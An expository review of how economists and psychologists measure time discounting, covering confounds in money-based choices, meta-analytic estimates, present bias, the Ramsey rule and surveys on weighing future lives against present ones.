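# Empirical Measurements of Individual and Intergenerational Time Preference

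## How a choice is turned into a discount rate

People usually value a benefit less when it comes later. Economists and psychologists call this time discounting, and since the late 1970s they have tried to measure it by observing or asking how people choose between something sooner and something later: $100 today or $150 next year, a cheap refrigerator or a more expensive one that uses less electricity, a safe job or a better-paid dangerous one. From each choice they calculate a discount rate, the percentage by which an outcome's value falls for each year it is delayed. The estimates range from below zero to thousands of per cent. Governments also apply discount rates to projects that affect people not yet born. One component of those rates, pure time preference, is disputed, and the dispute affects how much priority preventing human extinction deserves.

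Economists wrote about time preference long before they measured it. In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae asked why some societies save more than others, and he proposed several motives: care for one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life, and excitement at the prospect of immediate pleasure. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk later added that people form an incomplete picture of their future wants. In 1937 Paul Samuelson combined all these motives into a single discount rate. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) argue in their critical review of the field, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, that understanding these choices requires separating the motives again.

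### The discounted utility model

Samuelson's model gives the value that a person at time t places on a whole stream of consumption, up to a last period T:

$$U_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} D(k)\,u(c_{t+k}), \qquad D(k) = \left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^k$$

Here cₜ₊ₖ is what she consumes k periods from now, and u is her well-being in that period as a function of what she consumes. D(k) is the discount factor, the weight she gives now to well-being k periods away. A factor of 1 means she weights it the same as well-being now. The discount rate is ρ (rho). If ρ is 3 per cent a year, well-being ten years away has a weight of 0.74 and well-being fifty years away has a weight of 0.23.

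ρ has no subscript because the same rate is supposed to hold for every delay and every good. It applies to utility rather than money, which is the source of most of the difficulties. Samuelson himself thought it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a sum of this kind. According to Frederick and colleagues, economists adopted the model anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

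### From an answer to a percentage

Suppose someone is indifferent between 100 units of something now and 120 units in a year. The researcher looks for the rate that makes the two equal:

$$100 = \frac{120}{1+\rho} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho = 0.20$$

Someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $120 in a year has a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, or a one-year discount factor of 0.83. For a delay of n years, the annual rate is the nth root of the ratio of the later amount to the earlier one, minus 1. For a stream of payments, it is the rate at which the discounted payments add up to the initial cost. If a buyer is indifferent between a cheaper appliance and one that costs $100 more but saves $20 of electricity a year for ten years, the rate is 15.1 per cent.

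A single choice gives only a bound on a person's discount rate. Someone who takes 100 today over 120 in a year has a rate of at least 20 per cent. To estimate the rate more closely, experimenters offer her a series of choices to narrow down the point where she switches, or ask her to name the later amount she would value as much as 100 today.

The rate also depends on how compounding is treated. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019), a later review, defines the discount rate as the negative logarithm of the discount factor, which turns the 20 per cent above into 18.2 per cent. The difference is hardly noticeable at low rates but wide at high ones. If a person requires $400 next year in place of $100 now, the same answer gives a rate of 300 per cent with yearly compounding and 139 per cent with continuous compounding.

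The larger assumption is that money can stand in for well-being. The calculation is valid only if a person consumes each payment all at once when it arrives and changes nothing else in her life because of it. Hardly anyone does this. As Cohen and colleagues point out, only someone who cannot borrow or save at all, or who is perfectly short-sighted, would spend every payment on the day it came. Choices between dated sums of money reveal the rate of return a person requires on a payment, but inferring how she weighs her well-being at different times requires further assumptions. Yet more than 60 per cent of the 222 publications that Cohen and colleagues found in a 2014 literature search relied on such choices.

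### Time discounting and pure time preference

Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt that it will happen and the chance that one's tastes will change. They reserve "time preference" for a preference for utility now over utility later. Giving less weight to welfare only because it comes later is usually called pure time preference. A woman who would pay less for a concert next year than for one tonight, because the singer may fall ill before then, is discounting the concert. She would show pure time preference if next year's concert still counted for less when she was certain that it would happen and that she would enjoy it just as much.

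Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, draws a second distinction, between giving less weight to one's own later well-being and giving less weight to the well-being of other people who will live later. The first distinction applies to both kinds of discounting. A forty-year-old may give little weight to her health at eighty because she may be dead by then, or just because eighty is far off. She may give little weight to the health of someone born in 2150 because medicine will probably have dealt with the disease, or just because 2150 is far off. But she may also discount that person's health because the person is a stranger, a reason with no real counterpart when she discounts her own. Researchers call this social discounting, and it need not involve time.

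In *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2000) argued that pure time preference always concerns one's own consumption. He therefore considered it irrelevant to greenhouse policy, where for at least the first fifty years the rich countries bear the costs and the benefits go to what are now the poor ones. This is partly a matter of definition, since one can define a discount rate on welfare at a given date, whoever enjoys it. But a student who wants $120 next year in place of $100 now has revealed something about a delay she will experience herself, not about how she weighs the welfare of people in 2150.

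### What else a measured rate contains

Even when a choice falls within one person's lifetime, the measured discount rate reflects many factors besides pure time preference, and most of them raise the rate.

Someone who prefers $100 now to $200 in ten years may expect to invest the $100 at more than 7.2 per cent a year and end up with more than $200. If people can lend and borrow freely at one interest rate, they should take whichever offer is worth more at that rate, so the experimenter will measure the interest rate and learn nothing about time preference. This raises the measured rate for a patient person but lowers it for someone whose pure time preference exceeds the interest rate. In practice, measured rates are far above market rates. Poor access to credit cannot explain why a person with several thousand dollars in an account at 4 per cent would take $100 today over $150 in a year,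 and Frederick and colleagues conclude that many respondents ignore the market altogether.

Then there is the diminishing value of extra money. Take indifference between $100 now and $200 in a year. On money the rate is 100 per cent. But suppose that the utility of a sum is its square root. Then $100 yields 10 units of utility and $200 yields 14.14, and the equation becomes

$$10 = \frac{14.14}{1+\rho} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho \approx 0.41$$

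The same answer therefore gives a rate of 41 per cent on utility, so well over half of the original rate came from the shape of the utility function. How much this correction matters depends on whether the person thinks of the $100 by itself or as an addition to everything else she spends, which researchers cannot tell from her answer. If she adds it to spending of $30,000 a year, with the same square-root utility, an extra $200 is worth almost exactly twice an extra $100, and the rate stays at 99.8 per cent. For this reason, many researchers have assumed that small sums need no correction. Frederick and colleagues doubt this because a lot of evidence shows that people judge gains and losses on their own and not as changes in total wealth. They knew of only one study that measured each person's utility function separately and then corrected for it. That study, by Gretchen Chapman in 1996,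 found substantially lower rates on utility than on dollars.

Doubt about delivery also raises the measured discount rate. A person may have no pure time preference but see a one-in-ten chance that next year's payment never comes. That person will want $111 next year in place of $100 now, and the researcher will record a rate of 11 per cent. Experimenters usually tell their subjects to treat the later payment as certain, but it is unclear whether people can do this. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma tested the effect of certainty in 1995. They offered one group 100 Dutch florins immediately or 110 in a month, and 82 per cent took the immediate money. They offered another group a 50 per cent chance of each payment, and only 39 per cent chose the immediate option. Halving both chances should have made little difference if impatience alone explained the choices, so much of the appeal of the first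 group's 100 florins seems to have been that they were certain.

Inflation raises the measured discount rate because people who expect $100 to buy less in five years than it does today ask for more later. Expected wealth also raises the rate, for a reason similar to the one in the square-root example. A student who expects a salary in five years will get less out of an extra $100 then than she would now. The sight or smell of an immediate reward can also stir hunger or craving, which makes people value having it at once more highly. Whether this last effect is part of time preference is debatable. Frederick and colleagues would count it as time preference if the craving makes people want the reward more without enjoying it more, and as a confounding factor if they also enjoy it more.

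Anticipation and habit can have the opposite effect, making the measured rate lower than a person's true time preference. If looking forward to a holiday is itself a pleasure, a later holiday delivers more pleasure in total than an immediate one, so a person may put it off even though she gives future welfare less weight. Dread can likewise lead her to choose a painful appointment sooner, to spare herself the waiting. Anticipation and dread can even make the measured rate negative. People who grow used to a standard of living may prefer consumption that rises over the years, which also looks like patience. The effect of habit is less dependable, because models of habit also produce a preference for falling consumption under some conditions, depending for instance on how much a person has already consumed.

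Nearly every factor on the list inflates the rate, so Frederick and colleagues suspect that many choices would imply much lower rates, "possibly even zero", if researchers controlled for all of them. No one had yet run such experiments, but the suspicion still shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who interprets a measured rate as pure time preference.

### Several motives in one questionnaire

Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil (1989), in *Discount Rates Inferred from Decisions*, asked 204 economics and finance students to make hypothetical choices about money. The study combined four scenarios (postponing a receipt, postponing a payment, expediting a receipt, expediting a payment) with four delays from six months to four years and four sums from $40 to $5,000. The yearly discount rates ranged from 9 to 60 per cent across the 64 combinations, whereas Samuelson's single rate implies that they should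 all have been the same.

The cover story, as Frederick and colleagues retell it, introduces several confounding factors. The students were asked to imagine that they had arrived to collect money they had earned, only to hear that the public institute that owed it was "financially solid" but "temporarily short of funds". They were then asked how much they would want if they were paid later instead. Students might have doubted that an institute unable to pay today would certainly pay in four years. They had also lived through three-digit inflation. Real interest rates at the time were positive, so money in hand could earn a return. The instructions also mentioned that answers might vary with a person's "present or future financial assets", which could have prompted students to think about their expected wealth.

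Modest expectations of inflation and non-payment are enough to produce discount rates in the measured range. Suppose a student has no pure time preference and values money in proportion to what it buys. If she expects prices to rise by 10 per cent over the year and sees a 15 per cent chance that the institute will never pay, she needs 1,000 × 1.10 / 0.85, or about $1,294, in place of $1,000 now, which gives a measured rate of 29 per cent. The real students may not have reasoned this way, but the study's tests supported the hypothesis that people attach an implicit risk to delayed outcomes, as well as the hypothesis that they want compensation for any change in their financial position.

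### The Ramsey rule

Governments face a version of the same problem. The social discount rate is the rate at which a public decision-maker discounts future consumption or other goods, and here too one can separate the reasons. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, sets out the standard way of doing it. Imagine a project that takes a little consumption from people today and gives one unit to people at time t. How much is it worth giving up? That depends on two things: the weight Δ(t) on welfare at that date, and how much welfare an extra unit of consumption produces then compared with now. Writing u′ for the extra welfare from one more unit, the social discount factor is

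$$R(t) = \Delta(t)\,\frac{u'(c(t))}{u'(c(0))}$$

The yearly rate at which this factor shrinks is the social discount rate r, and it splits into two terms, known together as the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

The first term, δ (delta), is the rate at which the weight on welfare itself falls over time. The second term is the effect of growing richer, where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person and η (eta) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people consume more. If η is 1.5, a 1 per cent rise in consumption lowers the value of a further unit by about 1.5 per cent.

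If δ is zero, so that welfare counts the same whenever it occurs, η is 1.5 and growth is 2 per cent a year, then the social discount rate is 0 + 1.5 × 2, or 3 per cent a year, even with no pure time preference. After 35 years people consume twice as much, and an extra unit of consumption adds about 35 per cent as much to their welfare as it would today. This matches the discount factor for 35 years at 3 per cent. After a century the factor is down to 5 per cent.

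Small differences in r therefore have large effects over long periods. Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagree about how much to spend on slowing climate change, and Greaves attributes this almost entirely to their discount rates, 1.4 per cent for Stern and 5 per cent for Nordhaus. A benefit a hundred years away keeps about a quarter of its value at Stern's rate and less than a hundredth at Nordhaus's.

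Even δ can reflect something other than pure time preference. Stern set it at 0.1 per cent a year, and Greaves notes that this allows for the extinction hazard, the yearly probability that humanity dies out, and contains no pure time preference. In HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis*, too, pure time preference is only one component of the discount rate on utility. So a published social discount rate, like a student's answer about $1,000, may reflect little or no pure time preference. The 3 per cent in the example applies to extra consumption for people who will already be richer; with δ at zero, a year of happy life a century from now still has a weight of 1.

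## What studies of individuals have found

Frederick and colleagues tabulated the discount rates from 42 studies published between 1978 and 2002. The rates ranged from −6 per cent a year to infinity, at which a later reward counts for nothing. Most were well above market interest rates. The estimates did not converge over time, unlike physicists' measurements of the speed of light.

Some of the most extreme figures come from converting rates over short delays into yearly rates. A person who needs at least $110 next week to give up $100 today has a yearly rate of about 14,000 per cent, because the calculation compounds the weekly 10 per cent 52 times. Kirby and Marakovic, who offered real money at delays of 3 to 29 days, found rates from 3,678 per cent to infinity. Van der Pol and Cairns asked about delays of 2 to 15 years and found rates of 6 to 9 per cent.

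Redelmeier and Heller (1993) and Dolan and Gudex (1995) asked about health over periods of up to ten years, and both found a discount rate of 0 per cent. Johannesson and Johansson asked people to put a price on extra years of life 6 to 57 years away and found rates of 0 to 3 per cent. But studies of health do not always find low rates. Ganiats and colleagues' estimates ranged from below zero to 116 per cent. Frederick and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the same confounding factors that made them suspect that many true rates are much lower than the measured ones, and possibly zero.

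### How the question is put

The most common format is the choice task, in which people pick between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The first pair they see tends to influence their later choices. For example, people first offered $100 now or $103 next year will accept $120 next year more readily than people first offered $100 now or $140 next year. Researchers can reduce this effect by alternating very low and very high offers. The later reward is also usually the larger one, which gives people a hint that they should discount.

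In a matching task, people fill in a blank, such as the sum in a year that would be as good as $100 now. A single answer gives an exact discount rate, and the experimenter suggests no figure. But many people seem to use a rule of thumb. When asked what sum in n years equals $100 today, they very often just multiply 100 by n.

The measured rate also depends heavily on which quantity people are asked to supply. Frederick and Read asked people what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, and the median answer was $10,000, or about 17 per cent a year. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median was $50, or about 2 per cent a year. Peter Roelofsma found a similar gap when he asked about the late delivery of a bicycle. People wanted a median of 250 florins to wait nine months, but when he offered 250 florins and asked how long they would wait,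 the average was three weeks, which implies a rate twelve times as high.

Researchers can use rating and pricing tasks to avoid asking people to compare dates. People rate how attractive an outcome is, or say what they would pay for it, and one group can judge the immediate outcome while another judges the delayed one. George Loewenstein asked students what they would pay for a $100 restaurant certificate. Those who could use it at once and those who had to wait six months gave about the same price. The delay mattered only when he drew attention to it. The second group would then pay $10 to use the certificate six months sooner, and the first group wanted $23 to wait. Redelmeier and Heller's 0 per cent came from a rating task. These tasks do not always produce low rates, though. Kirby found rates of 159 to 5,747 per cent in a pricing task with real money and delays of up to a month.

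Two direct comparisons that Cohen and colleagues describe, from 2003 and 2016, found higher discount rates in choice tasks than in matching tasks. A third, by Hardisty and colleagues in 2013, suggests that choice tasks are more prone to anchoring but better predict behavior outside the laboratory, so it is not obvious which format gives the right rate.

### Decisions outside the laboratory

Studies of real purchases avoid the artificial questions but have other problems. Early researchers looked at whether people paid more for appliances that used less energy. The implied discount rates were 17 to 20 per cent for air conditioners, 138 per cent for freezers and 243 per cent for electric water heaters. Differences in patience are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Buyers may not have known how much they would save, or may not have believed the promised savings.

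Researchers have also inferred discount rates from workers' choices about whether to accept a higher risk of death for higher pay, since someone who discounts the future heavily will mind less about losing later years. Viscusi and Moore estimated a rate of 11 per cent from such choices. They later applied other statistical methods to the same data and got about 2 per cent, and then a range from 1 to 14 per cent.

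The best-known field study, by John Warner and Saul Pleeter, examined severance pay in the US military. When the military was cutting its numbers, it let more than 60,000 people choose between a lump sum and yearly payments. Enlisted personnel of one rank with nine years' service could take $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years, $66,852 in all. Warner and Pleeter calculated that the two offers were generally equal in value at a discount rate of 17.5 per cent. Interest rates were about 7 per cent, so anyone who could save or borrow near that rate should have taken the yearly payments. Over half of the officers and over 90 per cent of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum, which saved the government $1.7 billion.

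The sums were large and the payer was credible, which makes this better evidence than most questionnaires. But the yearly payments did not rise with inflation, which had been averaging 4.2 per cent. Cohen and colleagues point out the more serious problem that people who took the yearly payments also had to stay in a type of reserve role. Even a patient person had good reason to take the lump sum if she wanted to leave the military entirely. Simon, Warner and Pleeter's 2015 study of military retirement did not have this problem and found much lower discount rates.

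Recent work on cars also points to lower rates. Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer studied how the prices and sales of cars responded to the price of petrol. The discount rates they inferred were close to the interest rates buyers paid on car loans.

### The average after correcting for publication bias

Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, combined 927 estimates from 56 studies, nearly all of them experiments. The mean rate was 80 per cent a year and the median 37 per cent. They suspected that publication bias had raised the mean. Noisy experiments sometimes produce negative rates and sometimes huge positive ones. Researchers may discard the negative rates as implausible but keep the huge ones, which are less obviously wrong, and this would raise the published average.

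If this happens, the less precise estimates should be higher on average, and they were. Matousek and colleagues therefore averaged only the estimates with high statistical power, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and the mean fell to 33 per cent. Three similar corrections gave 15, 25 and 28 per cent, and an approach that relaxed some of the assumptions gave 63 per cent.

The 33 per cent is fairly uncertain. Most of these corrections assume that precise and imprecise experiments would yield the same average rate if researchers published everything. But many experimenters design their questions to measure low rates most finely, and many never offer a choice that could reveal a negative rate. Either practice could produce the same pattern as selective publication. The correction also does not remove the confounding factors. About 87 per cent of the estimates concern money, so the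 result mainly measures how people discount money and reveals little about pure time preference.

Matousek and colleagues also tested which features of a study go with higher rates. They ran regressions on many combinations of 22 variables and gave the most weight to those that explained the data well with few variables. Other things being equal:

| Feature of the study | Difference in the yearly rate |
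|---|---|
| Health instead of money | 35 percentage points higher |
| Other goods, such as holidays, instead of money | 44 points higher |
| Losses instead of gains | 15 points lower |
| Laboratory instead of field | 16 points higher |
| Participants in Asia | 39 points higher |
| Participants in Africa (two studies only) | 317 points higher |

Students were much less patient than other people in field experiments but only slightly less patient in the laboratory. Discount rates were lower when stakes were larger. They did not vary systematically with the length of the delay or with whether the rewards were real or hypothetical.

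Matousek and colleagues also found no systematic difference between matching and choice tasks. This is compatible with the gap between the $10,000 and $50 answers, since both came from matching tasks. Direct comparisons of the two formats are harder to reconcile with this result. They may be more reliable on this point, because separate studies that use different formats also differ in many other ways.

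### Present bias

Some people are impatient mainly about having things right now. A single yearly rate cannot describe them, so economists often add a parameter, β (beta), to Samuelson's discount factor:

$$D(0) = 1, \qquad D(k) = \frac{\beta}{(1+\rho)^k} \quad \text{for } k > 0$$

If β is 1, this is Samuelson's model. If β is 0.75, anything delayed loses a quarter of its value at once, and after that the ordinary discount rate applies. This is called present bias, and it makes people change their minds. Suppose a person with a β of 0.75 can have 10 units of pleasure on Monday or 12 on Tuesday. A week ahead, she prefers Tuesday, because β reduces both options equally. On Monday, the 12 units count as only 9, so she takes the 10.

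Read and van Leeuwen found that people choosing a snack a week ahead picked an unhealthy one 51 per cent of the time. When the time came to eat it and they could choose again, they picked an unhealthy one 83 per cent of the time.

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. They estimate the present-bias parameter β for money at 0.938 after correcting for selective reporting (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards, they estimate it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for rewards such as food and drink.

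Even the small present bias found for money can produce very high yearly rates over short delays. With a β of 0.938 and no other discounting, the measured yearly rate is about 2,700 per cent for a delay of a week, 6.6 per cent for a year and 0.2 per cent for thirty years. Present bias may therefore explain some of the highest rates in the 2002 table, but it adds almost nothing to rates measured over decades.

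### From 28 to 9 per cent in Denmark

In 2002 Harrison, Lau and Williams reported that Danish adults discounted money at 28.1 per cent a year. In *Discounting Behavior* (2014), Andersen, Harrison and colleagues estimated a rate of 8.9 per cent from experiments with 413 Danish adults in 2009. The later estimate allows for the diminishing value of extra money (the curvature of the utility function).

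To measure curvature, Andersen and colleagues gave each person 40 choices between lotteries as well as 40 choices between payments at different dates. People for whom extra money quickly loses value tend to avoid risky lotteries. From the lottery choices, the researchers estimated that the utility of a payment of x kroner is proportional to

$$(130 + x)^{0.35} - 130^{0.35}$$

where 130 kroner is roughly what a person spends in a day. Suppose someone is indifferent between 3,000 kroner now and 3,549 kroner in a year. On money, her rate is 18.3 per cent. In utility, the later payment is worth

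$$\frac{3679^{0.35} - 130^{0.35}}{3130^{0.35} - 130^{0.35}} \approx 1.087$$

times as much as the earlier one, so her rate on utility is about 8.7 per cent.

The figures for the whole sample are similar. The 2009 rate was 18.3 per cent without the correction and 8.9 per cent with it. The uncorrected 2002 rate was 28.1 per cent, so curvature accounts for 9.4 of the 19.2 percentage points between the two studies' estimates, or about half. The rest is the fall in the uncorrected rate, which must come from differences between the studies in participants, dates or design. However, curvature's share depends on which study's rate is corrected. If the correction had halved the 2002 rate, as it did the 2009 rate, curvature would account for about three quarters of the gap. An experiment from 2003 suggests that the correction was at least as large then, since it cut the rate from 25.2 to 10.1 per cent.

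The correction for curvature assumes that people value money the same way when they gamble as when they wait, which some economists dispute. Matousek and colleagues found no systematic difference in discount rates between studies that made the correction and studies that did not, but they were comparing different experiments. Andersen and colleagues applied the correction to a single set of choices, where it must lower a positive discount rate if people value extra money less the more they have.

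The Danes also showed no significant present bias. Their estimated rate was 9.25 per cent for a delay of one day and 8.85 per cent for a year.

### Whether choices about money reveal time preference

Curvature aside, Cohen and colleagues doubt that choices between dated payments reveal much about time preference, because people need not spend money when they get it. In the standard economic model, a twenty-year-old who receives $100 should spend about $5 more a year for the rest of her life, or roughly a penny a day. Getting the money next month instead of today would hardly change when she consumes anything.

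Experiments with effort give reason to doubt that choices about money reliably measure time preference. Carvalho, Meier and Wang tested people on low incomes before and after payday. Present bias changed with payday in choices about money, but did not differ significantly in choices about when to do a task. The money choices seem to have reflected how short of cash people were.

The gap between measured rates and market interest rates suggests that people do not follow the standard model very closely. Many people may treat money from an experiment as separate from the rest of their finances and imagine spending it straight away. Andersen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Danish choices in which the model fitted best when people were assumed to spend each payment within a day. If that is right, answers about money do contain information about time preference, though perhaps not much.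 Cohen and colleagues report that measures of time preference nearly always explain less than 5 per cent of the differences between people in behaviour such as saving.

Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026), in *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, tried to separate impatience from lack of cash by comparing what people said with what they spent. People may say they want money sooner because they have become poorer or because they have become more impatient. Greater impatience should raise their spending, whereas becoming poorer should lower it or leave it unchanged.

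Molnar and colleagues applied this test to the earthquake that struck L'Aquila in central Italy in April 2009. The Bank of Italy had surveyed households about their time preferences and spending before and after it. They compared households that felt the earthquake but suffered no damage with households that did not feel it. Among those that felt it, the stated one-year discount factor fell from 0.92 to about 0.87, so the yearly discount rate rose from about 9 to about 15 per cent. Those with savings to draw on also increased their spending on everyday goods and services by 11 per cent, or €175 a month. Together, these changes suggest that people really had become more impatient.

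Molnar and colleagues think stress is a likelier cause of the change than a shorter expected life, since stated patience fell most among the old and those already in poor health. A shorter expected life could also lower patience, but they calculate that a forty-year-old would have to expect 21 more years instead of 42 to account for the whole change.

The evidence from spending is weaker than the evidence from stated patience. Few municipalities were shaken without being damaged, so Molnar and colleagues also checked how often an equally large difference would appear if they assigned the shaking to municipalities at random. It appeared 1 per cent of the time for stated patience and 41 per cent of the time for spending, in the comparison with nearby households. Even if the result holds, the method shows only that people became more impatient, not by how much, so it cannot convert an answer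 about money into a rate of pure time preference.

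## What surveys about future lives have found

People's choices about their own money do not show how they weigh the lives of others, so researchers have also asked people to choose between government programmes that save some people now and others that save different people later. The best-known of these surveys, *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994), found steep discounting. It questioned about 3,000 American households by telephone, and the median respondent valued one life today as much as 44 lives a century from now. Later researchers changed the question, and the discounting disappeared in many versions.

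### One life today or several later

In the basic question, pollution will kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now unless the government acts. The government can afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. Programme A will save 100 lives now, and Programme B will save 200 lives in 25 years. The interviewer then usually asked again with a different number of lives saved by B, higher for people who had picked A and lower for people who had picked B.

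Cropper and colleagues ran three surveys in 1990 and 1991. The delays before lives would be saved were 25 and 100 years in Maryland, 25, 50 and 100 years around Washington, and 5 and 10 years in a national sample. They kept the question abstract because, in pretests that described real programmes, people reacted to details such as the use of incinerators and paid little attention to when the lives would be saved.

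| Delay | Future lives worth one life today (median) | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 to 45 | 3.8% |

The rates assume continuous compounding. The paper's introduction gives 3.4 per cent for a century, but that is the mean of a fitted curve, and 44 lives correspond to 3.8 per cent. If people discounted lives at a constant rate, the last column would show the same figure in every row. Instead, a life loses more than half its weight in the first five years. Taken at face value, the medians imply that the loss then slows to between 5 and 6 per cent a year from year 5 to year 10, and to under 3 per cent a year from year 50 to year 100. These two rates are rough because the medians come from different samples.

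Respondents also disagreed widely. About 10 per cent had negative discount rates, choosing the later programme even when it saved fewer people. At a delay of 25 years, 38 per cent preferred saving 100 lives now to saving 4,000 later. At 100 years, 47 per cent preferred saving 100 lives now to saving 7,000 later. If just 3 or 4 per cent more had made that choice, the median for the 100-year delay would have been higher than any number of lives in the survey.

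The national survey also included choices between $10,000 now and a larger sum in five or ten years. Over five years, the median discount rate was 20 per cent for money, close to the 16.8 per cent for lives, and people who always chose the immediate $10,000 also discounted lives more heavily. Cropper and colleagues found this "comforting", since the US Office of Management and Budget had long argued that agencies should discount lives at the same rate as costs. But the two sets of questions were similar and came in the same interview, which may have made the answers more alike. People who answered the money questions first also discounted lives more heavily than people who started with the questions about lives.

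### The reasons people gave

In the Washington survey, interviewers asked people who had always chosen the present to explain why. About 32 per cent said one should live day by day, and 31 per cent said technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future. Another 15 per cent said the future was uncertain, and 6.5 per cent said the life they saved might be their own or a relative's.

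Only the first of these reasons looks like pure time preference, and even "live day by day" could mean that people can't plan far ahead. People who trust in technology reject the question's premise. If medicine will save the future victims anyway, Programme B saves nobody, so someone who cares equally about everyone could still choose A.

In *Discounting Human Lives*, an earlier report on the Maryland and Washington surveys, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1991) asked Maryland respondents who had chosen the present both times to pick a reason from a list, and 47 per cent picked the statement that future lives "will be saved some other way". Most of the measured discounting remained when these people were left out, at least in the earlier decades. The mean rate for a century fell only from about 3 per cent to 2.7 per cent. When Cropper and colleagues let the rate decline steadily over time, leaving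 these people out lowered it from 8.7 to 7 per cent in the first year and from 1.7 per cent to zero in the hundredth.

Many of the people who remained may still not have been weighing lives against each other. In Washington, about 44 per cent chose to save lives now, whether the alternative was to save 1,000 people in fifty years or 15,000. In the national survey, 12 per cent of people facing a ten-year delay said they would never choose the later programme, however many lives it saved. The formula converts such an answer into a very high discount rate, but the answer could equally reflect a refusal to let anyone die now, or disbelief that programmes would produce results decades later.

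Doubt about whether the later programme will work could produce the median answers. Suppose a respondent counts every life equally but sees only a one in six chance that the later programme will save anyone who would otherwise have died. She will want it to save six people for each person saved today, which is the median answer for 25 years. To give the median answer for a century, she would have to put the chance at about one in 44. That estimate is very pessimistic, though less so if she expects a cure for most cancers by then.

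Self-interest seems to have played a small part. Forty per cent of the national sample said they had thought about how the programmes would affect them or their families, but these respondents were not significantly more likely than others to choose saving lives in the present. Older people discounted more, however, and when the delay was 25 years or longer, so did people with children under 18 at home. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while the children are young.

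Some people with negative rates said they felt responsible for future generations. Others may have thought too little was being done for those generations.

### Other ways of asking

In 2003 Shane Frederick reported a test of whether the wording of the question affected the result. He gave 401 people different versions, and the implied discount rates varied widely. In many versions, the responses showed no preference for current generations over future ones. He argued that each wording leads people to think about some considerations, such as uncertainty, and overlook others.

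*Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes one of his versions. Registered voters and students chose between saving 300 lives in their own generation and saving 100 each in their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Eighty per cent chose the equal split.

Frederick's results refute the idea that Cropper and colleagues had found the rate at which Americans discount future lives. No single rate fits answers that change this much with the wording. But the results do not establish that the true rate is zero, and the 80 per cent is weaker evidence for zero than it looks. Both programmes save 300 people, so a person who counts all lives equally and only cares about the total has no reason to prefer either. People who chose the split presumably cared about fairness between generations, and a taste for fairness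 can hide a good deal of discounting. Suppose the value of saving n people in one generation is the square root of n, so that spreading the benefit is better than concentrating it, and suppose each generation counts for half as much as the one before. The two programmes are then worth

$$\sqrt{300} \approx 17.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{100}\,(1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 17.5$$

Someone with these values would choose the equal split while giving her grandchildren's generation a quarter of the weight of her own.

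Graham and colleagues used Frederick's format to survey a representative sample of nearly 10,000 British adults. They described three health policies that would each start next year, run for 30 years and cost the same. After the first round they worried that people had picked the equal option just because it looked fair, so they replaced it with one that favoured later generations.

| Policy, with millions of lives saved in own, children's and grandchildren's generation | First version | Second version |
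|---|---|---|
| A: 3, 2, 1 | 13% | 23% |
| B: 0, 3, 3 | 26% | 22% |
| C: 2, 2, 2 (first version) or 1, 2, 3 (second version) | 54% | 51% |
| No preference | 8% | 5% |

Graham and colleagues calculate that Policy A is worth almost three times as much as Policy B at a constant discount rate of 3.5 per cent. Yet between 73 and 80 per cent of people chose B or C. The pattern was weaker when the policies prevented disastrous floods instead of deaths. About three in ten then chose the policy that did most for their own generation, and four in ten chose C. Britain had just had a winter of severe flooding, which could have shifted the answers in either direction.

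Cropper and colleagues asked about anonymous people at a given date and raised the number of future lives until respondents switched their choice. Graham and colleagues instead asked about "your children's generation" and "your grandchildren's generation", and each of their policies saved six million people in total. Their survey therefore shows which pattern of benefits people prefer, but not how many future lives they would trade for one life now.

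Most of the answers do not fit any discount rate. Suppose a person adds up the lives, multiplying the weight of each generation by a fixed number to get the weight of the next. Policy A is best if that number is below 1, Policy B is best if it is above 1, and all three policies are equally good if it is exactly 1. Policy C is never better than both of the others, yet it was the most popular choice every time. It was about as popular when it favoured later generations as when it treated all three generations alike. Perhaps many people wanted every generation to get something, or avoided the two more extreme options.

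Generations are also a poor measure of time here. A sixty-year-old's grandchildren are probably alive already, and a policy that runs for the next 30 years could save them while they are young. Cropper and colleagues also asked about programmes that would save people of different ages immediately, and the median respondent thought saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving about seven 60-year-olds. Some of the British support for later generations may be a preference for saving the young, which would help explain why that support was weaker for floods. Parents also answered differently in the two countries. In the American surveys, people with children at home discounted more over long delays, whereas in Britain people who had never had responsibility for a child were the most likely to choose Policy A for saving lives.

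### Uncertainty

If doubt about the future explains the preference for saving people now, the preference should shrink when researchers state the odds. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law et al., 2024) tested this in six studies with 5,095 Americans recruited online.

In one study, participants chose between a 50 per cent chance of saving one person now and a chance of between 0 and 100 per cent of saving one person in the future. On average, they switched to the future person when the chance reached 58.4 per cent for someone living 100 years from now and 65.5 per cent for 100,000 years from now. If people value a chance of saving a life in proportion to its probability, participants gave a life in 100 years a weight of 50/58.4, or 0.86, relative to a life now. Cropper's median respondent gave it a weight of about 0.02.

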